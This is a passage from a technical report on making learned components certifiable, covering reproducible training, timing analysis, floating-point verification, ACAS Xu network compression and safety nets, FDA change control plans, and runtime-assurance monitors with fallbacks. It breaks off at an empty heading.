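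A small change can be enough to make a simpler network repeatable. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), replacing the one operation that varied between runs added about 1% to training time. The paper reports that PyTorch's general deterministic setting adds 20–30%.

All of these methods repeat a result on the same kind of machine. Donaghy and colleagues wanted training that anyone could check bit for bit on different hardware. They fixed the order of additions in every sum, banned the combined multiply-and-add step, and treated numbers very close to zero as zero on every chip. They also computed each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, because different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed.

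Their language model trained about 5 times more slowly than an optimised ordinary version on 48 GPUs. On eight GPUs, the slowdown was 6.8 times with 8-bit integers and 12.2 times with 16-bit floating point. A public audit may justify this slowdown, since outsiders cannot be expected to own the same machines as the developer. A manufacturer that keeps its original training computer can get most of the benefit with a much smaller slowdown.

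### Finishing on time

Worst-case execution time is a proven upper limit on how long a computation takes on given hardware. A flight controller that updates 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each cycle, so a correct command that takes 25 milliseconds to compute arrives too late. The longest time measured in 10,000 test runs may be shorter than the longest possible, so analysts instead find the slowest path through the program and add up the longest time each instruction on it could take.

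A simple neural network performs the same multiplications for every image, so its slowest path is easy to find, whereas conventional code may take thousands of different paths. A language model's slowest case is harder to find because the length of its answer varies. Most of the difficulty with timing comes from the hardware.

Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Suppose a read takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 100 nanoseconds from main memory. A network that reads 100,000 weights will spend between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds reading them. If analysts can't prove which weights will be in the cache, they have to assume 10 milliseconds, even if the reads usually take close to 0.1 milliseconds.

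When several processor cores share a memory, one program may also have to wait while another uses it, so the limit on the network's running time depends on everything else running on the chip. The problem is worse on GPUs, where thousands of small tasks compete for the same memory. Manufacturers publish little about how the chip orders them, so analysts lack the detailed hardware model they need.

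Some chips avoid this by running operations on a fixed schedule. Groq's compiler, for example, decides in advance when each operation will happen. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* compares inference on a Groq chip and an NVIDIA GPU. On the GPU, the deterministic version took 1.8 times as long as the usual version. The GPU times had a margin of about 5%, while the Groq result is a single figure with no margin.

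A developer with a small network can also turn it into plain C code for a simple processor. ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace research centre ONERA and its partners, generates this code from a description of a trained network, in a form that suits traceability and timing analysis. Predictable code of this kind runs each loop a fixed number of times, reserves all its memory in advance, and never switches between kernels while running.

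Such code loses most of the speed of parallel hardware. If a simple processor can do 100 million multiplications a second, a network that needs 100,000 will finish in a millisecond, but one that processes camera images and needs a billion will take 10 seconds. Pai's sign detector has little more than a second to process 12 images. A GPU could easily meet that deadline in normal conditions, but the developer would struggle to prove that it always would.

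Methods that make answers repeatable do not necessarily make them arrive on time. When Xin and colleagues ran Detent with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds, although the answers still did not depend on the batch. Gond and colleagues' method takes longer whenever it has to regenerate tokens, so its running time depends on rounding differences that are hard to predict.

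### What lower precision costs

Converting a network to 8-bit integers makes it repeatable, smaller and often faster, but it also introduces rounding errors. If the weights range from −1 to 1, 255 evenly spaced levels are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can move each weight by up to 0.004. Many of these errors cancel out, but the converted network's output may still differ from the original's when an input is close to a decision boundary. This is one reason EASA's process includes verifying the model again after conversion.

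Donaghy and colleagues measured the effect over a whole training run by training the same design on the same data in the same order, once with 8-bit integers in their reproducible software and once with 16-bit floating point in ordinary software. After 400 billion tokens, the integer version's loss was about 0.2 nats higher, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on a geometric average. But it trained about 1.8 times as fast as a reproducible 16-bit version.

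An early attempt also became unstable after about 2,000 training steps because the spacing between the integer levels drifted away from the range of the weights. Recalculating the spacing at every step solved this and added about 2% to training time.

These figures probably overstate the accuracy lost in most certified products. Developers usually train in floating point and convert the finished network to integers, which reduces accuracy less than training with integers from the start. A detector that only chooses between "sign" and "no sign" may also lose less accuracy from rounding than a language model that chooses among thousands of tokens. Developers still need to measure the loss for their own task, especially on rare inputs, because an average can hide it.

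### Proofs that fail in the deployed code

Some developers want to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, instead of relying on samples. In a 2023 report, EASA and Collins Aerospace identified such formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. However, the leading tools for neural networks analyze them as if they used exact arithmetic, while the program that runs on the aircraft rounds its numbers.

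Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show the difference with SoftSign, a simple function that some networks apply to the output of each unit:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit floating point, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. If an alarm sounds at 0.9375 or above, this slight increase in the input switches it off, even though a valid proof for exact arithmetic rules that out.

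Manino and colleagues therefore tested tools that analyse the program itself, including its rounding. They prepared 912 small C programs, about half of which violated a stated property, and gave eight tools up to 15 minutes of processor time on each. On average the tools reached the right verdict in 11% of cases, the wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. The table shows how quickly performance fell as the programs grew.

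| What the program contained | Right verdict, average | Wrong verdict, average |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a network | 42% | 4% |
| One function applied to a unit's output | 25% | 16% |
| One standard mathematical function | 16% | 14% |
| A network built for the tests | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| A network from a control or trajectory task | 0–3% | 0% |

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, with 371 right and 121 wrong, but all its mistakes were false alarms, which waste engineers' time without approving a faulty program. PeSCo declared 10 faulty programs safe. ESBMC got 162 right and made no mistakes. Its 2025 version got 231 right but made 10 mistakes, and its 2026 version made none but got only 114 right, so newer versions are not reliably better.

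Rounding does not overturn most results. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties that had been shown to be false by tools that treat numbers as exact, and replayed the violations in C code. All but two of the properties still failed. This supports the violations such tools find, but it provides less support for their proofs of safety, because a single bad input is enough to invalidate a proof.

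Developers can protect some proofs against rounding by leaving a margin. If they can show that rounding never changes the output by more than ε, and that the exact network's output is always at least *t* + ε, then the deployed program's output is always at least *t*. This works for thresholds, although finding a reliable ε for a large network is difficult. It does not work for the SoftSign property, which has no margin.

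For very small programs, the surest method is to try every input. Manino and colleagues did this to establish the right answers for their single functions. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer that checks a billion a second can try them all in just over four seconds. With two such inputs, it would need almost 600 years.

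## Replacing a network with a table or rules that can be checked in full

Testing every combination of inputs is practical when a component has few inputs and each takes few values. Developers can often limit the values by rounding. If a controller has three inputs and the software rounds each to one of 40 levels, there are only 64,000 combinations, and a computer can check them all in moments. The developer can store the right output for each combination in a lookup table, or keep the network and correct its errors. Checking every permitted input is the strictest way to make a learned component predictable. Engineers have studied this approach most closely in aircraft collision avoidance.

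### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect possible mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them. The FAA developed it to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners carry now. ACAS Xa, for airliners, gives vertical advisories such as "do not climb". ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). When no action is needed, the advisory is "clear of conflict".

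Engineers describe encounters as a Markov decision process rather than writing a rule for each one. The process assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small one to disturbing the pilot. A computer then calculates a score for every advisory in every situation, without any training on data, and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the best score.

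The table for horizontal advisories takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers reduced the original by a factor of 180. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the reduced table, which holds five scores for each of 120 million situations. Each situation combines seven values: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian and colleagues suggest that about 120 MB would suit existing aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

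Most of that space holds the scores. Three bits are enough to record which of five advisories is best, so a table of advisories alone would need only 45 MB. But the system uses the scores when the other aircraft's position is uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft is at A, where turning left scores 10 and turning right scores 9, and a 40% chance that it is at B, where left scores −50 and right scores 8. Left is best at the more likely position, but its weighted average is −14, compared with 8.6 for right. The system also combines scores when several aircraft are nearby.

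### Compressing the table with networks

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. The usual training method, which minimises the average squared error, gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because the best two scores are often nearly equal. When the table gave a turning advisory, the network gave the same one only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors more heavily if they could change which advisory came first raised this to 90–94%. Over the whole table, the network chose a different advisory at 2.02% of points and took up 2.4 MB.

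One large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore split the task among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. The smaller networks were slightly faster than the table.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. A difference this small could be due to chance. The networks gave fewer alerts but reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often. An answer that differs from the table's is therefore not always worse, and a network can improve on the table between the table's points because its output varies more smoothly. But simulations cannot show that every difference is safe.

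### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove the differences instead of estimating how much they matter. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on every point in the table.
2. Run the trained network on every point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
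4. In flight, round the measurements to the nearest point and look it up among the stored errors. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

They call the combination a safety net. Training quality affects only the size of the system, because a better network has fewer errors to store, and even a poor one gives the right answer at every point once its errors are stored.

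They tested the method on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They tried networks of different shapes, then trained each of the chosen ones five times and kept the best. Training took 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 hours for the vertical. In the table below, a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
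|---|---|---|
| Subsystems, each with its own network | 40 | 9 |
| Points in each subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a system based purely on ACAS X tables would need, and conclude that both totals would fit on current aircraft computers, some of which have 512 MB of memory. But the 4 GiB figure is for a much fuller system. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. At four bytes per score, the complete HCAS table would take only about 41 MiB, and the VCAS table about 1.2 GiB.

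The safety net also discards the scores, because its networks learn only which advisory is best, so it is fairer to compare it with a plain table of advisories. At one byte per point, that table would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than half the size of the corresponding safety net, and would need no network. The table is compact because each entry's position identifies its point, whereas the VCAS safety net uses about 280 bytes for each stored error. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter format would shrink that safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the VCAS table to about 17 MiB.

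The network therefore saves little or no space for these two systems, but it might save more at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid of similar fineness over the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per subsystem for ACAS Xu and 130 million for ACAS Xa. Forty plain tables of 1.2 billion bytes would take 48 GB. If the networks still got 99.65% of points right, there would be 168 million errors to store, which would take about 3.5 GB at 21 bytes each. That is far smaller than the tables but still too big for a computer with 512 MB. The networks might also make more errors on the harder task, and Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their results as size estimates for a certified ACAS X.

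They also write that ACAS X cannot run on current aircraft hardware, which is too broad. Bianco points out in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the FAA approved the system years ago. Julian and colleagues write that a simpler compression method, which exploits the many situations with identical scores, was enough for the vertical tables of ACAS Xa. The memory problem mainly concerns the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu.

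### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues say that their safety nets guarantee "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space". This guarantee covers only the grid points, and real aircraft are almost never exactly at one.

The horizontal grid has a point every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding can change the other aircraft's recorded direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that shifts its recorded position sideways by about 3,100 feet, six times the distance that defines a near collision. The points are closer together at short range, where precision matters most, but the guarantee does not cover the gaps between them.

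Rounding also replaces interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring points. Suppose the other aircraft is above, and "climb" scores −2 at altitude differences of both 1,000 and 1,250 feet, while "clear of conflict" scores −6 at 1,000 feet and −1 at 1,250. With interpolation, the advisory changes from "climb" to "clear of conflict" at 1,200 feet. With rounding, it changes at 1,125 feet, so the warning ends sooner. Christensen and colleagues say that the original tables use interpolation, but Julian and colleagues report that the horizontal one uses the nearest point. If so, rounding removes interpolation only from the vertical system.

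The guarantee also depends on the computer that runs the networks. Christensen and colleagues trained and timed them on a workstation, and rounding differences on the aircraft's computer could cause an error at a point not among the stored errors. The developer can prevent this by repeating the full check on the final code and hardware. Running all 36.5 million vertical points takes about 28 minutes at the average speed on the workstation's processor, so a computer 100 times slower would finish within two days.

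### Covering the gaps between points

An earlier design also gives a guarantee between the points. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) divides the range of inputs into boxes with table points at their corners. For each box, software tries to prove that every advisory the network could give inside the box is one the table gives at a corner. If the proof fails, the system uses the table instead of the network for that box.

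This takes much more computation. With both aircraft at fixed speeds, there were 304,000 boxes. A fast, approximate tool dealt with most of them in about 15 minutes, and exact tools took another 48 to 63 hours for the rest, depending on the network. If the speeds could vary, there would be about 37 billion boxes. In about 13% of the boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the guarantee is looser because any of those advisories counts as correct.

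*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the exact tools, also called Reluplex, and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Fixing which units output zero reduces the rest of the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

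Reluplex avoids trying them all. It searches for an input that would violate a stated property. At first it lets some units break the rule about negative sums, then it repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into positive and negative cases only after several repairs have failed. If the search ends without finding a violation, none exists. In practice, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

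Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. This took about eight hours in total. They proved another property, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 networks in 110 hours, but the tool ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property of a single network. In one case it found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table, a fault that had also appeared in simulations.

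One property failed on 35 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away, and Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A proof is therefore only as useful as the property it establishes, and ten properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified. Reluplex also rounds its calculations, so its proofs are not completely certain.

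*Reluplex* shows that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Levy and Perl conclude that exact proof is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units, but that limit depends on the network and the property, and the tools keep improving. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) lists several newer tools, including the winner of the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2024. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

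### Whether the table is right

A safety net reproduces the table exactly, including any mistakes in it. The table could also give the right advisory at each moment and still allow a collision later, because each advisory changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined how the 45 networks behave over whole encounters. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, which makes a network behave like a large table. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any could be reached from a normal starting position. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

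Even so, they usually found a collision in less than a minute, and they confirmed it by replaying it without the rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back into danger. When they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes.

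Random simulation was much worse at finding these failures. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, most batches of that size produced none. Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so these failures may come from the table itself or from the compression. If they come from the compression, a safety net could prevent them.

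Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, tested the table for vertical advisories in version 13 of ACAS X. They first proved mathematically which advisories are safe in which positions, then compared the table with these results at all 648 billion stored combinations. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

In some cases the advice would have caused a near collision. For example, an aircraft was climbing on a path that would have avoided the other aircraft, but the table's advisory was "do not climb". If the pilot stopped climbing and the system did not change its advice, the two aircraft would come too close. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

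Many of the doubtful advisories were harmless because a later advisory would correct them. After allowing for this, Jeannin and colleagues still found between 32 million and 899 million combinations in which the table's advisory failed their safety test but another would have passed. The number depended on how quickly and strongly they assumed the pilot would react. Their test is cautious, so some of these cases may also be safe. But it could miss unsafe cases, because it covers only the stored points and assumes that the other aircraft does not manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticises earlier analyses of the system for such severe restrictions.

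Experts have examined the table for years, and regulators accept it as part of a standard, which supports using it as the specification. But "100% correct" means only that the software matches the specification. The developer still needs separate evidence that following the specification prevents collisions.

### How the full check fits EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues match their method to the objectives in EASA's concept paper. The table gives the main ones.

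| EASA objective | What the developer must provide | What a check of every point provides |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Limits on the errors the model will make on new inputs | No errors at any grid point |
| LM-10 and IMP-11 | Tests of the trained and installed models against requirements | A comparison with the table at every point |
| LM-12 and IMP-09 | Evidence of stability over the whole operational design domain | Results for every point, including extreme ones |
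| LM-13 and IMP-10 | Evidence of robustness in adverse conditions | Results for all unusual combinations on the grid |
| LM-16 and IMP-12 | Confirmation that verification is complete | An exact count of the inputs checked |

The strongest match is with the objectives on requirements, because the table gives the required advisory at every point, whereas a network that recognises signs has no written requirement for each image. LM-04 is usually difficult because statistical limits on a large network's errors tend to be too loose to be useful. Checking every point makes those limits unnecessary. It also justifies using the same data for training and testing, normally a serious mistake, because the network will never receive an input outside that data.

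This reasoning depends on accepting the rounded grid as the whole operational design domain. A simple range check can detect inputs outside the grid's limits, but another part of the system must decide what to do with them. The objectives for the installed model also require the full check to be repeated on the aircraft's hardware. EASA's proposed Issue 03 divides LM-04 into an estimate before testing and a confirmation afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that a full check satisfies the requirement for confirmation, but the statistical bounds remain too loose for the estimate.

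Developers would still have to assemble the evidence into an argument that a regulator can follow. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* does this for ACAS Xu with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it.

### Why cameras are out of reach

If each of *d* inputs can take *n* levels, the number of cases is:

cases = nᵈ

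If each input is rounded to one of 40 levels, three inputs give 64,000 cases, five give about 100 million, and ten give about 10¹⁶. Coarser rounding helps only a little, because halving the number of levels for ten inputs divides the total by 1,024, while adding two inputs at 40 levels multiplies it by 1,600.

Every pixel of a camera image is an input. An image of just 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, has as many possible forms as a pair of 32-bit inputs, and a fast computer would take almost 600 years to check them all. A usable image has far more possible forms, so faster computers will not make a full check possible.

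A safety net for images would also need a table with the correct answer for each image. Collision avoidance has such a table because engineers can calculate the best advisory from a few numbers. Nobody can calculate whether an arbitrary grid of pixels shows a No Entry sign, so developers train a network to recognise one.

Developers can still use a table for part of such a system. In the refuelling drone, a network has to find the basket in the camera image, but it outputs only a position. A separate controller could use a table to steer by rounded values of that position and a few other measurements, and engineers could check every combination of those values. The steering would then be predictable, though a wrong position from the network would still lead to the wrong manoeuvre.

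### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the other aircraft closer than 5,000 feet?" Each answer leads to another question or to a final decision, called a leaf. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and together the boxes cover every possible input. Software can therefore check a safety property one leaf at a time, and the result applies to all inputs, not just to points on a grid. If the tree is small, a person can also read it.

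Developers can extract a tree from a trained policy by fitting it to records of what the policy does. The tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead it into situations that are missing from the records. VIPER, a method from 2018, therefore puts the tree in control, records what the policy would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to the larger set of records. It also weights each situation by the gap between the scores of the best and worst actions, so a situation where they score 10 and 9 gets a weight of 1, and one where they score 10 and −50 gets a weight of 60.

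Julian and colleagues measured how well decision trees could replace the ACAS Xu table. Trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of points, three times the error of the 2.4 MB network. Only the largest tree they tried was more accurate than the network. At about 20 bytes per node, a 100 MB tree has around five million nodes, which is too many for a person to read, though software could still check them.

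Trees need so many leaves partly because each question compares one input with one threshold. Suppose the right rule is to turn when the other aircraft is less than 20 seconds away. On a graph of distance against closing speed, the boundary is a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate with steps. Smaller steps are more accurate but need more leaves. Engineers can avoid the problem here by dividing distance by closing speed and giving the tree the result as an extra input, but they have to know in advance which calculation will help.

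These results may make trees look worse than they would be in use. Julian and colleagues fitted their trees to the whole table without giving dangerous situations more weight, whereas VIPER does give them more. They also did not simulate flights with the trees, and it is hard to infer from errors at 6% of points how many more collisions would result. Many control tasks need far fewer distinctions than collision avoidance, and a small tree may lose little there.

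### What learning adds when the answers are known

In ACAS X, engineers had calculated a table of every answer before anyone trained a network. The network stored those answers in less space, and its ability to handle new inputs helped only between the table's points. A safety net removes that benefit, because it rounds every input to a point whose answer is already known. The network's only remaining benefit is compression, and a plain table of advisories does at least as well on the two systems that Christensen and colleagues tested.

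Learning can contribute more if the developer starts with the network. Suppose engineers train a policy in simulation to control a machine with four measured inputs, and nobody has calculated the best action for each situation. They could round each input to 100 levels, run the policy on all 100 million combinations, and store its choices in a table. The table would then contain learned behaviour, and the machine would not need the network. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding usually makes a controller only slightly worse, and the method works with any type or size of network.

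The engineers would have no correct answers to compare with this table. They could check each entry against limits such as "never turn towards an aircraft within 2,000 feet", and work backwards from possible accidents as Bak and Tran did. This would show that the policy satisfies the rules they thought to write down, but not that it always gives the best action.

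## Keeping flexibility within approved limits

Freezing a model, removing its random choices and storing its answers in a table all restrict it before it enters service. Developers can sometimes keep more of its flexibility by agreeing on limits with the regulator. In American medicine, a manufacturer can get a plan of future changes approved and then improve its model within that plan without a new application each time. In aviation, engineers can limit the harm that any version of a learned component can do by adding a simple, conventionally certified monitor and switching to a fallback when the component behaves unsafely.

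### What a change control plan contains

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A predetermined change control plan relaxes this expectation. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance, which is not binding, divides a plan into three parts.

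The first part describes the changes. In its 2024 text, the FDA recommends that they be limited in number, specific, and testable by the manufacturer. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, or make it work with another brand of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

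The second part, the protocol for making and testing each change, covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version. They then compare the new version with both the latest one and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each version only had to be within 2 percentage points of the last, five updates could lower a detection rate from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

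The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

The FDA illustrates the limits with a hypothetical intensive care alarm whose plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model gives fewer false alarms and still detects enough emergencies, the manufacturer can release it. But if the model also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing it. A plan therefore allows only the improvements that the manufacturer foresaw, although learning is often attractive because it finds unexpected ones.

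### When to withdraw a change

The rules are strictest before release. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

The FDA gives much less detail about withdrawing a version already in use. Its 2024 text lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether they will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger this return, or at what values.

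AEGIS is their attempt to fill that gap with software that makes the decision by fixed rules. In a trial with a model that predicts sepsis, it rejected any new version that detected less than 65% of cases. It sent a version for clinical review if it detected less than 66%, or if its detection rate was more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model's 72.3%. When the researchers added records from a second hospital to the training data, one version detected 70.2% of cases. That was well above both fixed limits, but AEGIS sent it for review because it was 2.1 points below the original. The researchers chose these limits for illustration, and a real device would need limits based on the harm a missed case can do.

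AEGIS can also raise an alarm about the version already in use, based partly on whether new patients' data differ from earlier patients' data. Afdideh and colleagues tested this measure on real records from two hospitals. It gave no false alarms on batches of patients from the original hospital, and it flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the other hospital but missed some smaller ones. A hospital might therefore treat hundreds of patients before learning that its model no longer suits them. The measure also can't detect a change in how the same symptoms relate to the disease.

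### A second version released under a plan

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change plan, and its maker, IMVARIA, used the plan to develop a second version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, report the results in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

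The first version used only the scan. The second adds another network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software falls back on the first version. The plan required the second version to meet the original targets and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity, the share of those 83 that the software identified, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly ruled out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that the new version was right about eight of them. The improvement could be due to chance, but the new version easily passed the test, which required it not to be much worse than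 the old one.

That test was lenient because a version several points worse might also have passed. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, though repeatedly reusing them would inflate the scores. Even so, a plan can cover more than new training data. In this case, the company added a new type of network and new inputs without another application.

### How many devices have a plan

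Few manufacturers use these plans, though estimates vary. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The studies evidently selected or counted devices differently, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 of the 43 for the other two years.

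Fifteen of the 28 plans in the 2024 count were for radiology devices, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. Dabek and colleagues consider the low numbers a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. One barrier may be that manufacturers have to design the tests for a future version before they know what that version will need.

A plan could save its users a lot of time. In the earlier example of an ageing model, cutting the approval delay from six months to one would lower the average error rate from 8% to 5.5%.

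### Learning in service under a plan

There is no clear public example of a plan that has allowed a device to keep learning in service. The FDA does not rule it out. It says it will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, including continuous updates, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues described marketed devices as "generally locked", with controlled validation for any change, even one within an approved plan. Exceptions may exist, since "generally" allows for them and public summaries of plans can omit confidential details.

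Other regulators are stricter or less clear. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China does not allow devices to learn while in use and requires a new submission if retraining changes performance by a statistically significant amount. The EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

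In practice, a change plan makes it faster to replace one fixed model with another. This helps when a model slowly goes out of date, but not when an aircraft's network makes a dangerous mistake in flight.

### A monitor and a fallback

Engineers can guard against such mistakes with the simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It works like this:

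1. The learned component proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. A runtime monitor uses trusted sensors to check that the aircraft is within safe limits and will stay there.
3. If it will, a switch passes the command to the controls.
4. If not, the switch hands control to a simpler fallback, which brings the aircraft to a safe state.

The developer certifies the monitor, the switch and the fallback by conventional methods. The safety argument depends on these parts, so the learned component doesn't need readable requirements, and in principle it could choose at random or learn in service. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this kind of arrangement, called run-time assurance. ASTM first published it in 2017 for drones and later widened it to other aircraft.

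The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative based at Texas A&M University, examined the idea in a project called AFE 87. Its members included Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, NASA and the FAA. One of the project's founding questions was when a simplex architecture cannot work (AVSI, 2020). In *Final Report AFE 87*, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) conclude that such an architecture could keep a system safe enough if the monitor can detect and stop bad behaviour in time. They still advise against models that learn in service.

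### Switching early enough

A monitor that waits until the aircraft has crossed a safety limit is usually too late, because the fallback needs time and space to recover. Suppose a drone is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area. Its speed is *v*, up to *t* seconds pass before the fallback starts to brake, and the fallback slows it at a rate *a*. The monitor then has to switch when the distance to the edge is still at least:

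distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the margin needed to stop is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. At 40 metres per second it is 220 metres. Errors in the measured position or a tailwind would increase both figures.

The learned component cannot use that space, but the size of the space depends on the design. A fixed limit of 220 metres would be safe at every speed up to 40 metres per second, but it would keep the drone far from the edge even when it was flying slowly. If the monitor recalculates the distance as the speed changes, a drone moving at 5 metres per second can fly to within about 6 metres of the edge. A fallback that could brake twice as hard would also leave more room, reducing the distance needed at 20 metres per second from 60 metres to 35.

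American F-16 fighters have used similar logic since 2014 to protect pilots from their mistakes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It takes over only when that path comes too close to the ground. Pilots can therefore fly low and fast, which their job requires, as long as an escape remains possible.

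Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned component. If it resumes as soon as the drone is just inside the limit, it may steer straight back toward the limit, and control could switch back and forth many times. Requiring a wider margin before the return prevents this, but the drone then spends more time on the fallback.

### When a monitor makes things worse

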